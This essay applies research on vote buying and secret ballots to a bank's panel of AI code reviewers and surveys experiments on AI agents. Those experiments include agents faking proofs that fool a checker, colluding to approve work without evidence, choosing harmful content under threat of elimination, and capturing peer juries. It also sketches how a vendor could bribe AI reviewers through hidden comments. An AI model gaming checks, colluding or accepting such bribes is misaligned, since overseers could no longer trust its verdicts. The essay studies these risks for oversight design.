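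They compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were more common than in the median municipality, and by 16.2 points where they were less common. In a regression for 1957, a municipality whose proportion of inquilinos to voters was 14 points (one standard deviation) higher gave the right about 6 points more of the vote. By 1965 this link had disappeared.

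Comparing municipalities removes any nationwide swing against the right, but not the effect of a party that appealed especially to farm workers. The Christian Democrats, who formed in 1957, may have been such a party. They became popular with rural voters in the 1960s and won the presidency in 1964. In the 1961 parliamentary election, the first after the reform, the change was smaller and often not statistically significant. Baland and Robinson had expected politics to take time to adjust, but the delay also fits the Christian Democrats' rise. Nobody had recorded how many inquilinos voted, so Baland and Robinson ran the analysis under six different assumptions. The results generally pointed the same way, but they weakened when the analysis allowed each province its own trend.

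Land prices give a second measure, from closer to the date of the law. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up study which found that the 1958 reform lowered land prices by about 26% in areas where the inquilino system predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with an estate as well as for the land. Part of the fall may instead reflect a fear that freer voters would elect governments hostile to large landowners.

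A vendor could use the landlords' method on the bank's contractor. If the contractor also does well-paid work for the vendor, the vendor can threaten to take that work away. An auditor looking for a suspicious payment would not find one.

### Small polling stations

A secret ballot hides individual votes, but officials may still publish the totals for each polling station. Colombia first used an official secret ballot in 1990, and *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (Rueda, 2017) found that vote buying there was more common where polling stations were smaller, because a small station's total lets a buyer check on sellers as a group.

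Suppose a broker pays 40 people to vote for a candidate, and every other voter at the polling station has a 30% chance of supporting that candidate. If the station has 100 voters, the broker expects 58 votes when all the sellers comply and 38 when half of them vote for someone else. The other 60 voters rarely shift the total by more than 7 either way, so the broker can easily detect the cheating. If the station has 2,000 voters, cheating by half the sellers still removes only 20 votes, but chance can now shift the total by about 40, so the broker can't tell whether the sellers cheated.

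Small polling stations often serve small communities, where brokers know the voters and may have other ways of checking on them, and studies of this kind have to allow for that. The broker also learns only how many sellers cheated, not which ones, so has to reward or punish the whole group.

### When an offer weakens trust in secrecy

Vote buyers may not need evidence of how people voted if voters believe the buyers have it. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that an offer of money can itself create this belief, because a voter may reason that nobody would pay for votes without some way of checking them.

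In a 2012 survey of Mexican voters, 74% of those who hadn't received an offer completely agreed that their vote was secret, compared with 64% of those who had. This could be because brokers seek out people who already doubt that the ballot is secret. To test this, Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which a rival candidate's broker either did or didn't offer them goods, with the version assigned at random. Participants then rated how likely the broker was to be able to find out their vote. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 1.04 without an offer and 1.22 with one. The difference is small and the election was imaginary, but brokers choosing doubtful voters can't explain it, because the offers were random.

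A laboratory game with 70 students in Abu Dhabi produced a much larger effect. Some students played candidates, who had a 40% chance of being able to see a voter's choice and punish it. Voters knew this figure but not whether the candidate they faced had this ability. After an offer of money, 83% thought the candidate could see their vote, compared with 10% when there was no offer. An offer also raised their chance of voting for that candidate from 6% to 63%.

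The students had good reason to conclude that a candidate who made an offer could see the votes. Candidates who could see the votes made an offer about 64% of the time, compared with about 18% for those who couldn't. An offer should therefore raise a voter's estimate that the candidate can see the votes from 40% to about 70%. The students' average was 75% on a measure that accounted for their confidence. In a real election, though, candidates who can't check votes might make offers freely to appear as if they can.

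In the panel's case, a vendor could therefore claim in a hidden comment that it will see the vote, whether or not that is true. A person who doubted the claim might still comply to be safe. Experiments on models could test whether they would do the same.

### Georgia's reversible shuffle

In 2026, a researcher showed that AI had made it easier to check how people voted in the US state of Georgia, where ballots are supposed to be secret. Voters there choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. The scanner saves the votes from each ballot under an apparently random number, and outsiders can request these records to verify the count. But the scanner's software generates the numbers by a fixed rule, and anyone who reverses it can put the ballots back in the order in which they were cast. Researchers disclosed the flaw in 2022. A corrected version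 had been certified since March 2023, but Georgia hadn't installed it.

Max Springer, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton who doesn't work in security, gave the 2022 research to an AI coding agent that cost him $20. Springer reports in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that the agent took a few hours to recover the order of 1.52 million ballots from the state's May primary, 98.9% of those cast in person in 114 counties.

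Combining the order with the public lists of who had voted early identified only about 1% of the early in-person voters that Springer analysed. A voter could be identified this way if, for example, they were the only Democrat from their precinct to vote on a particular day. To identify more voters, Springer obtained scanner logs and check-in records for two places. In Heard County, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters to a ballot and the rest to within a single swap. Springer reports the same result for 1,860 voters at a busy centre in Cherokee County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that more than 2,200 people in total were identified "with fair certainty".

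A reader commenting under Springer's post disputes that certainty. People don't always scan their ballots in the order they checked in, and one person who leaves without voting would throw off every later match. The reader also points out that Springer can't confirm a match without exposing someone's vote. Gabriel Sterling, an official in the secretary of state's office, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the matching still involved a fair amount of guessing.

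A voter who wants to sell their vote could remove most of the guesswork in finding their ballot. Springer notes that most precinct scanners display a running count of ballots, so the seller could send the buyer that number straight after voting. Once the records were published, the buyer could sort them and find the ballot. The seller could give a false number, but wouldn't yet know which nearby ballots had the votes the buyer wanted. Selene avoids this problem by giving voters their numbers only after the list of votes is public.

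The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw for harmful purposes. Sterling told the Associated Press that mail ballots would be an easier way to buy votes (Brumback, 2026, *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*). The Georgia case therefore shows that receipts had become easy to produce, but not that vote buying increased as a result.

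Georgia's secretary of state responded by ordering officials to remove the ballot numbers from anything they release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Georgia Holds Emergency Election Meeting After a Researcher Used AI* (2026). Ben Adida, the founder of VotingWorks, told the state election board in October that this largely dealt with the flaw. Marilyn Marks, who runs the election-security group Coalition for Good Governance, objects that insiders and contractors can still see the numbers, and says the state should stop recording them. In November her group announced a lawsuit asking a court to stop VotingWorks from accepting traceable files, according to Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026). Counties send VotingWorks the files because it helps them audit the results.

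In another comment under Springer's post, David Jefferson suggests a simpler remedy. The scanner could sort the ballots by the choices marked on them. Nobody could then recover the order of voting from the file, but anyone could still recount the votes. The contractor could likewise list approvals before rejections in the panel's log and leave out names and times. Sorting wouldn't protect a voter whose ballot had a unique pattern of choices, or a model whose written reasons identified it.

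### Publishing the discussion as well as the vote

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank, is a rare case of a committee whose votes were public before its discussions were. The bank taped meetings to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the bank revealed that it had kept transcripts, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected publication.

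In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software that sorts speech into topics to compare how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. They expected publication to affect newer members most, because those members had more to gain from impressing outsiders.

The newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and using more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But they also became more conformist and took less part in the debate over interest rates. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members discussed next. The newer members' influence grew, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

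The study covers one change at one committee, and other things there may have changed in the same years. It also measures how members talked, so it can't show directly whether they set better interest rates. No outsider was offering bribes, so the study shows how publication affects honest members who care about their reputations. Prat's earlier model of reviewers who want to look skilled predicts this kind of conformity.

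For the bank, the result is mildly encouraging about reasoning traces, since deciders who expect readers may work more carefully. However, the members' incentive came from their careers. A model would have a similar incentive only if its developer trained it on how its reasoning looked to readers, and then it might also learn to write what they wanted to see. If the traces were also released after five years, a vendor could hardly use them to improve its next submission, although a patient one could still use them as receipts.

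### Votes for rent

DAO votes are usually public and fall outside the election laws that ban vote buying, and some DAOs have open markets for votes. On Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, people who lock up the exchange's tokens vote on how to divide newly issued tokens among its trading pools. A project that wants more money in its pool can offer a reward on a marketplace such as Votium, which divides it among those who voted for that pool. These deals are easy to enforce because the votes are public. The votes divide a subsidy among competitors, so selling them does less obvious harm than selling a seat on an oversight committee.

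Someone bought votes in an election for such a seat at Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum whose DAO votes with a token called ARB. A company called LobbyFi pays ARB holders for the use of their votes and sells those votes to others, while the holders keep their tokens. In April 2025, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH, or about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. That is about a twentieth of a cent per vote, while the tokens were worth over $6.5 million. In another sale, 20.1 million votes sold for less than $150.

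Hitmonlee.eth used the votes to support Joseph Schiarizzi for the DAO's oversight and transparency committee, a post that could pay nearly $100,000 over a year, including a bonus. Schiarizzi said he hadn't asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

The purchase did not win Schiarizzi a seat, although CryptoSlate's article describes the vote as having decided a new committee member. In the Arbitrum forum thread *DAO Discussion*, the delegate team WinVerse reports that twelve candidates stood for three seats and that the bought votes lifted him into the top five. With five seats, the bought votes might have decided one. It is unclear what would have happened if the purchase had stayed secret, because some voters may have turned against him when they heard about it.

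The election used software that hid votes while voting was open. This didn't prevent the sale, because the buyer dealt with LobbyFi instead of thousands of token holders. LobbyFi had a business to protect, so the buyer could trust it to deliver the votes. Like the Chilean landlords, it supplied votes in bulk, so the buyer didn't have to check on each voter.

### The Security Council election

Later in 2025, a governance-security firm called blockful bought votes from LobbyFi to support its own candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council, a group of twelve people who can make emergency changes to the network and veto the DAO's decisions. The firm announced the purchase in *Governance Security*, called it a stress test and said it would resign if it won. A participant in the discussion put the cost at 1.4 ETH.

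Blockful did not win. Delegates who still had votes in reserve used them to push it out of the top six, according to Entropy, another participant in the DAO. Entropy criticised the test for risking Arbitrum's reputation and said that blockful had offered to resign only under pressure. Blockful replied that it had made the offer in its first post and had raised the danger privately months earlier.

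The test is poor evidence of what a hostile buyer could achieve, because blockful announced its purchase minutes after making it. A buyer who kept quiet might have given the other delegates less time to respond. Blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million. April's prices suggest that renting the votes attached to those tokens could cost far less than buying the tokens, if enough holders were willing to rent them out.

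Public voting helped the defenders here because they could see blockful's position and react while voting was open. They couldn't have done this if the votes had been hidden until the end. The bank's panel has no reserve of voters who could react in this way, but the contractor could create one by calling in extra reviewers whenever a vote looked suspicious.

The DAO had begun debating a ban on vote buying after the April purchase. Most replies in *DAO Discussion* were against a ban. Opponents argued that it would drive sales out of sight, and that the DAO knew who had bought the April votes only because LobbyFi worked in the open. The DAO would get no such warning from a Dark DAO. Other participants worried that open sales would make people stop trusting the DAO's decisions, and one proposed requiring bought votes to be spread across several candidates, as delegates already had to do with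 votes for themselves.

WinVerse suggested limiting how many votes a delegate could give to one candidate. With a limit of 10 million, LobbyFi would have had to give about half of its votes to other candidates, but WinVerse thought Schiarizzi would still have finished in the top five. A seller could also get around the limit by splitting its votes among several accounts, since a blockchain account doesn't show who owns it.

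Others who replied proposed paying holders to vote or to delegate to active members, so that they would have less reason to rent out their votes. Even a small reward might compete with what a buyer offered, since at April's rate someone with 10,000 tokens would have earned at most about $5 from the sale.

### Causes, and what differs for AI

None of these studies randomly assigned voters to secret or public ballots and then counted the bribes. The evidence from Chile comes closest to showing that secrecy changed behaviour, because the places where landlords had the most control changed the most, but it covers votes and land prices rather than bribes. The evidence from Georgia and Arbitrum has no comparison group. It shows what a buyer could learn or buy, but not how much less buying there would have been if the votes had been impossible to check.

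Some restraints on human vote buying, including the threat of legal punishment, are also missing when the voter is an AI model. In Georgia it is a felony to reveal how someone voted, and Sara Tindall Ghazal, a member of the state election board, told the Associated Press that this should deter people from exploiting the flaw. Laws against bribery can likewise deter a vendor or the contractor's staff, but they can't deter a model, so when the vendor makes the offer directly to the model, only the vendor risks punishment.

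Another obstacle to vote buying is the sense of duty that leads some people to vote without payment and others to refuse a bribe. People differ in this, so a buyer has to find the ones who will sell. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same training, so a wording that sways one copy will probably sway others given the same prompt. A vendor that found one could use it against every panel that included the model.

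We can't estimate the price of a vote on the bank's panel from elections and token votes either. Voters and token holders sell cheaply partly because one person's vote almost never changes the result. A single vote often changes the panel's result, so a human member who cared about the bank would want much more money. A briber might get a model's vote just by finding the right words, or might be unable to buy it at any price.

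## Experiments with AI agents that judge one another

A vendor can buy a model's vote only if offers change what models do. Researchers have promised models money, threatened them with removal and had them approve or reject one another's work. No outsider in these experiments offered an AI judge something for a particular verdict, so each experiment covers only part of what the vendor would try.

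### Promised pay and threatened removal

Belotti and colleagues found that their models did no better when promised money. In some runs they also told the models to behave as a human participant would, but this made no difference, whether or not they promised money. The instruction is relevant to bribery because a model might respond to a bribe simply by imitating people who take one.

But the test left little room for extra effort to show. Even without a promise of money, the models averaged at least 90% on four of the eight tasks. They averaged only 25% on Sudoku, but each answer, including the reasoning, had to fit into 2,048 tokens, so a model could not have worked much longer. Approving a bad change takes no extra work, so a promise of money could change a model's vote even if it didn't improve its Sudoku score.

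Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, studied how AI models choose between scoring well and avoiding harm. Ten models played investors. In each round, they picked a meme about a news event, posted it to an online community and earned points from simulated votes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The prompt included a warning that moderators might remove such memes. In one version, a model also had to reach a financial target to stay in the game.

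All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they risked elimination, by an average of 14.83 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 19). GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. Sakib and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the elimination rule, not to the reward or to threatening language in the prompt. This fits the finding that promised pay had no effect, although the two studies used different tasks.

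Nobody told the models which memes would earn most, and they chose harmful ones at the higher rate from the first round, before they could learn from experience. They seem to have started with the belief that offensive memes are popular. Several models also chose harmful memes often without any pressure, including Gemma 3 12B, which did so 79% of the time.

Under pressure, most models also mentioned the harm less often. In the ordinary game, GPT-5.1's reasoning contained a word about harm or risk every time it picked a harmful meme, but in the survival game this fell to 43%. When asked about 92 memes outside the game, the models called 81 of them harmful, but in the survival game they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. Sakib and colleagues then had three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves. These models mentioned harm more often, but they also recommended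 harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points on average.

For the bank, a reasoning trace that does not mention a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it. However, the study searched for a fixed list of words, so some models may have expressed their concern in other terms.

The elimination rule resembles the Chilean landlords' threat of dismissal more than a bribe. It was part of the game's instructions, and on the bank's panel only the contractor can write the instructions. A vendor could imitate the rule with a code comment claiming that the contractor drops reviewers who reject too many changes, but none of these studies tested whether models believe such a claim from a stranger. Wang's audit experiment suggests that the apparent source matters, since the models there gave way to a senior partner but became more stubborn when offered a job with the client. The contractor could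 also create the pressure by accident if it told the models that it replaces reviewers who hold up too much work.

### Models in public office

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave AI models official powers and looked for abuses. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own goals and authority. A program acting as game master passed messages between the agents and decided the results of their actions. It did not introduce temptations of its own.

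The agents worked under one of three authority structures, which the researchers labelled communist, socialist and US federal. These are simplified scenarios, not models of real countries. They differ in how far they concentrate executive power, who oversees it and how they coordinate the economy. The socialist version spreads authority widely and relies on collective oversight. The researchers also tested GPT-5 mini without the political labels and saw broadly the same pattern of failures.

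The researchers cut the transcripts into 28,112 segments, and a separate model judged them. They counted a run as corrupt if the judge found at least one segment in which an agent abused its authority or exchanged favours, and was confident enough that the abuse was serious. The table gives the share of corrupt runs for four of the six models.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
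| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table only partly supports Vedanta and Kumaraguru's conclusion that the authority structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail under every structure. The socialist structure did best with each of the first three models, but the worst structure was communist for GPT-5 mini and federal for Claude. Under the communist structure, replacing GPT-5 mini with Claude cut corruption by 65 points, more than any change of structure did for either model.

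They attribute the 4-billion-parameter model's results to its capability, arguing that a capable enough model overwhelms weak constraints. This does not fit well with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable and did much better. Most of the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs for each combination, so Claude's 0% and 60% would differ by about six runs.

All these rates depend on the AI judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, though the judge was slightly less likely to report a problem. A run counts as corrupt if the judge reports even one segment, so if it wrongly reported one segment in 200, a clean run of 100 segments would have a 39% chance of counting as corrupt. A check of 200 segments could easily miss an error that rare. False alarms would affect all three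 structures, so they would distort the comparison mainly if some structures produced longer transcripts than others.

### A rule that nobody can follow

It is hard to tell from these simulated governments why the agents broke the rules. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang used a simpler game in which the incentive is easy to calculate. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe how it works. Two agents play ten episodes, each with five steps:

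1. **Work.** Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug. The system keeps a log of everything the agent did with its tools.
2. **Messages.** The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, about 1,000 characters in all. The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters.
3. **Verdicts.** Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log. The log never fits, so the only permitted verdict is to reject.
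4. **Rewards.** The game pays 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, which means accepting correct work or rejecting faulty work. Both agents see the combined reward and learn whether their own verdict was right.
5. **Notes.** Each agent writes a private note, which it keeps for later episodes along with its memory of the game.

In Luo and colleagues' runs, the other agent's work was correct 87% of the time. An agent that accepted everything could therefore expect 8.7 points from its own verdict, while one that obeyed the rule could expect 1.3. Agents that obeyed the rule repeatedly learned that their verdicts were wrong.

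Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the logs. This happened at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models. On the ten task sets that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at the tasks themselves, and its agents colluded in 82% of episodes.

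All 100 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that had been rejecting accepted the next time in 97% of cases after such a note, and in none after any other note. An auditor reading these notes would have had good warning, unlike one who relied on the models in *MemeEconomy* to mention harm.

An agent in this game gains by accepting whether or not the other agent accepts in return, so accepting need not involve the deal that "collusion" suggests. Luo and colleagues paired ordinary agents with agents they had trained to obey the rule. The ordinary agents still accepted without a log in 69% of their verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were ordinary. If they had been trading approvals, they should have stopped when their partners did not reciprocate.

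Some pairs did make a deal. In one exchange between two Gemini agents, one proposed that they accept each other's work if the conclusions seemed reasonable. But even these agents were responding to a shared reward from the game. No outsider offered them anything for a verdict, and the game never rewarded a wrong one, so the arrangement was closer to a badly designed bonus scheme than to a vendor bribing a reviewer.

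Obedience may not have served the principal better, either. An agent that always rejects lets no faulty work through, but it also rejects all the correct work. The ordinary agents accepted faulty work in 10.5% of their verdicts when the logs didn't fit. That rate may be far too high for a bank worried about security holes, but the bank could not run its software if it never approved any work. It would be better to let reviewers see the evidence.

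### What keeps the approvals going

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied whether the habit lasts once it has formed. It used the same game but with only two rounds of messages. Each pair of agents was saved after the second episode in which both had accepted, so that it could resume from that point several times, with one thing changed each time. There were 15 pairs for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

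| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, and an audit message explains why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, with no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, with no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

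Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The reward therefore started the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to keep it going. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended and reminded itself to follow the rules, but still accepted.

When one agent was replaced, the two never accepted together because the newcomer always rejected. But the agent that stayed still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. With GPT-6 Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

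Deleting part of the agents' memory usually didn't stop the collusion. Cahyono tested three models, removing either the agents' past messages, their private notes or the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion. The exception was GPT-6 Luna without its past messages.

Cahyono dealt with the cause by repairing the channel. The agents were told that they could now send complete logs, and one agent in each pair was given faulty work. Accepting was now allowed, so the test was whether the other agent noticed the fault. It accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. The agents had kept a habit of accepting summaries, but they still read the full evidence when they had it.

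Cahyono followed only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to collude might have returned to the rule more easily, so the rates may be too high. The main results also come from one kind of task.

For the bank, these experiments suggest looking at what the models remember. If each review starts afresh, a panel can't carry over a habit like this or a promise to return a favour. If the contractor adds past verdicts to the prompt to make reviews consistent, it may also pass on bad habits from earlier reviews. A contractor that replaces one suspect model should check whether the others have picked up the same habit.

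### Training agents to hold out for evidence

The contractor could instead punish approvals that turn out badly. Luo and colleagues show why this gets harder as the agents under review become more competent. Suppose a reviewer with no log scores +1 for a verdict that turns out right and −1 for one that turns out wrong, plus an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting blindly still pays better than rejecting whenever

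λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.87, the extra penalty has to exceed about 11 to make the reviewer reject. If the other agent is right 99% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 196. Whoever sets the penalty must know how reliable the other agent is and adjust the penalty as that reliability changes.

Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, avoids the problem by scoring verdicts on the evidence behind them. The rewards in training are:

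| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Full log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always scores higher than accepting, however good the work is likely to be. A correct verdict with the log scores higher than either, so rejecting everything is not an agent's best strategy. A program compares text to check whether the log arrived, so the agents can't pass the check by persuasion.

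The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 short games and tested it on new tasks. Both agents accepted without the logs in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% afterwards. The agents solved 87.0% of their own tasks before training and 86.5% afterwards. When the messages were long enough to carry a log and the full log arrived, trained and untrained agents alike accepted about 92% of the time.

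The training also worked when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the length of the messages. A trained agent with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so one reviewer can resist even if the other has given in. The trained agents still received the same feedback that their rejections were wrong, but were much less likely to conclude that they should relax the rule.

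The trained agents were not strict in every setting. When complete logs could get through, they still accepted work without a complete log in 33% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. In many of these cases, nearly all of the log had arrived, or the whole log had arrived in a slightly different format.

PROVE trains agents to resist a pressure that its designers could describe in advance. Luo and colleagues did not test a vendor's offer, which is a different pressure. The method also needs a mechanical check on whether a reviewer had the evidence. The bank could check that a model had received a code change and its test results, but it would be harder to check that the model had weighed them properly.

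### Groups of a hundred agents

On a larger panel, seeing the other votes could change a vote. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) simulated 100 agents deciding which items to admit to a shared knowledge base. Each agent belonged to one of seven behavioural types, so the results come from assumed behaviour rather than from language models reading real submissions.

Johnson's system gives more weight to agents with good records and uses commit-reveal, which hides votes until everyone has cast theirs. Its precision, the share of admitted items that deserved admission, was 0.826 under moderate adversity, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. Under heavier adversity, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740.

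Hiding the votes added 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points of precision, more than any other part of the system. Without hidden votes, the system would have done worse than a simple majority vote. Weighting agents by reputation added 3.2 points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under heavier adversity.

This is a reason to keep votes hidden for a while even when nobody is offering bribes. It has little bearing on vote buying, because a buyer who waits for the reveal still gets receipts.

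Google DeepMind has published a case in which a problem both spread and came to light through open records. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), the researchers wanted to study how 100 agents would work together on 71 mathematical problems. A program checked each proof, and accepted proofs went into a library that all the agents could read. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

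After almost an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem, so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true while its wording stayed the same. The checker accepted the resulting proof. Other agents found the false proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

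Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents used the trick without much hesitation. Another 5% held back at first and then joined in, some because they saw false proofs pass and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Honest agents were also running out of problems to solve, because the first agent to submit a proof took the problem out of circulation. Of the rest, 24% refused to cheat and protested, while 62% never noticed.

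The protesters found the fraud by reading the same library. One agent tested the trick, confirmed that it worked, and reported it without using it. But the reports went to a channel nobody was watching, and the agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise its author.

The researchers argue that cutting the agents off from one another would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. It would clearly have removed the audit, since the protesters needed the library. Whether the cheating would still have happened is less certain, because the method spread through the library, though some agents might have found it on their own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses this question by planting one cheater in a network of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so copying can't account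 for all the cheating in a group.

In terms of the bank example, the agents gamed the checker without buying anything. A public archive of approved changes could help a vendor in the same way, by showing which kinds of flawed code get through. It would also let an honest vendor notice the flaw and report it, though this would help only if someone at the bank read the report.

### Juries that a coalition can capture

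Google DeepMind then gave agents the powers that the protesters had lacked. In *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which it posted on 4 December 2026, 100 agents again worked on the 71 problems. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions, mostly with Gemini 4 models.

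Without any means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of the proofs were fraudulent. When agents could hold juries, they used them to withdraw every fraudulent proof and expel every offender in the tests, and they punished no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

The jury system failed when about half the agents belonged to a dishonest coalition, which could take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and juries of agents designated as "police" resisted the coalition better.

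A simple calculation suggests why the coalition's size matters so much. Suppose each jury has five members, drawn at random from a large population. If 20% of the agents are dishonest, they hold a majority on about 6% of juries. At 30% the figure is 16%, and at 50% it is half. When a captured jury expels an honest agent, the coalition's share of the population rises, which makes the next jury easier to capture. An independent jury prevents this because expelling agents from the group doesn't change who sits on it.

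The perfect record below that threshold may not carry over to code review. Once an agent has pointed out that a proof redefines its symbols, any juror can confirm it. But reviewers can disagree in good faith about whether code is dangerous, which makes it easier for a coalition to hide its collusion.

The study also starts with the coalition in place, so it can't show how much a vendor would have to pay to form one, for example by buying the three votes it needs on the bank's panel.

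### The missing experiment

An experiment on bribed AI judges would need to vary independently whether a buyer can see how a model voted and whether the buyer has offered it anything. The bank's panel could be the setting. Five models review a series of code changes, and the researchers plant a flaw in some of them. The table shows the four groups.

| | Buyer sees only the result | Buyer sees each vote |
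|---|---|---|
| **No offer** | How often models approve flawed code anyway | Whether having an audience changes their votes |
| **Offer for approval** | Whether an offer works without a receipt | Whether it works better with one |

The experiment needs a group with visible votes and no offer because publicity can affect honest deciders too, as it did at the Federal Reserve. Receipts help the buyer if the offer raises approvals of flawed code by more when the buyer can see the votes than when they are hidden.

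The experiment also needs controls for the wording of the offer, because a comment that promises a reward for approval includes a request for approval, and a model may simply be following that request. Some models should therefore see the same request without a reward, and others should see a reward for a careful review, whatever the verdict. If all three comments had the same effect, the vendor would have found a way to manipulate the model's instructions rather than buy its vote.

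Measuring a price is harder because the reward has to affect the model's choices. The results from *MemeEconomy* suggest that staying in the game could be such a reward. Each model could need a certain number of points to remain on the panel, and lose some whenever the bank found a flaw that the model had approved. The buyer could then transfer points to the model. The price would be the smallest transfer at which the model approved a flawed change in, say, half of the trials.

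The bribery formula predicts how this price changes when votes are hidden. In the earlier example, the buyer had to promise 10 when it saw each vote and 26.67 when it saw only the result. A model that followed this pattern would be responding to its chance of being paid. If its price were the same in both cases, the model would be responding to the offer itself, and hiding votes would not make it more expensive to bribe.

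Secrecy might still discourage the buyer, so the experiment also needs buyers with something to lose. People or other models could play the vendor with a fixed budget and keep whatever they didn't spend. The researchers would record how much the buyers offered and whether they stopped when they could no longer see the votes. Buyers should get several attempts with different wordings, so the researchers can measure how much they learn from seeing individual votes.

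*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) already has some of the setup needed to test vote buying, in a simulated conference where 50 model agents both write and review papers. Some agents belong to secret alliances of five, and may give an ally's paper the top score or mark down a rival's. The agents know that each dishonest score has a 1% chance of being audited, and that an agent caught this way is suspended for two rounds. Researchers could add a buyer from outside the alliances and vary whether the scores carry the reviewer's name. They would also have to change the instructions, which list false scores among the options, because a reviewer that chooses one may be playing the game as described instead of betraying anyone.

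The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose that models approve 5% of flawed changes without an offer and 10% with one. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 430 reviews in each of two groups. Showing that the offer worked only when votes were visible would take about 730 reviews in each of the four groups. These figures treat the reviews as independent, so the researchers would need many different code changes rather than a few repeated hundreds of times. They would also need several models, because an offer whose wording failed on one might work on another.

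## Who should be able to check an AI overseer's decisions

The bank has to decide who may read its panel's records before that experiment is done. So far, the case for hiding them relies on an analogy with the secret ballot, but the panel differs from an electorate in an important way.

### Voters and legislators

Citizens vote in secret because they answer to nobody for their choice, while legislators vote in public so that the people they represent can see how they voted and replace them if necessary. The bank's panel is like the legislators because it decides on the bank's behalf, and the bank can't replace a bad reviewer without knowing which one it was.

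Secrecy can also protect a corrupt contractor. A contractor that publishes only the word "approved" could run one model instead of five, or none. Transparency International points out that automation leaves fewer people who could report corruption, and those who remain may lose the skills to recognise it. It therefore wants citizens, academics and civil society groups, as well as state authorities, to have access to these systems.

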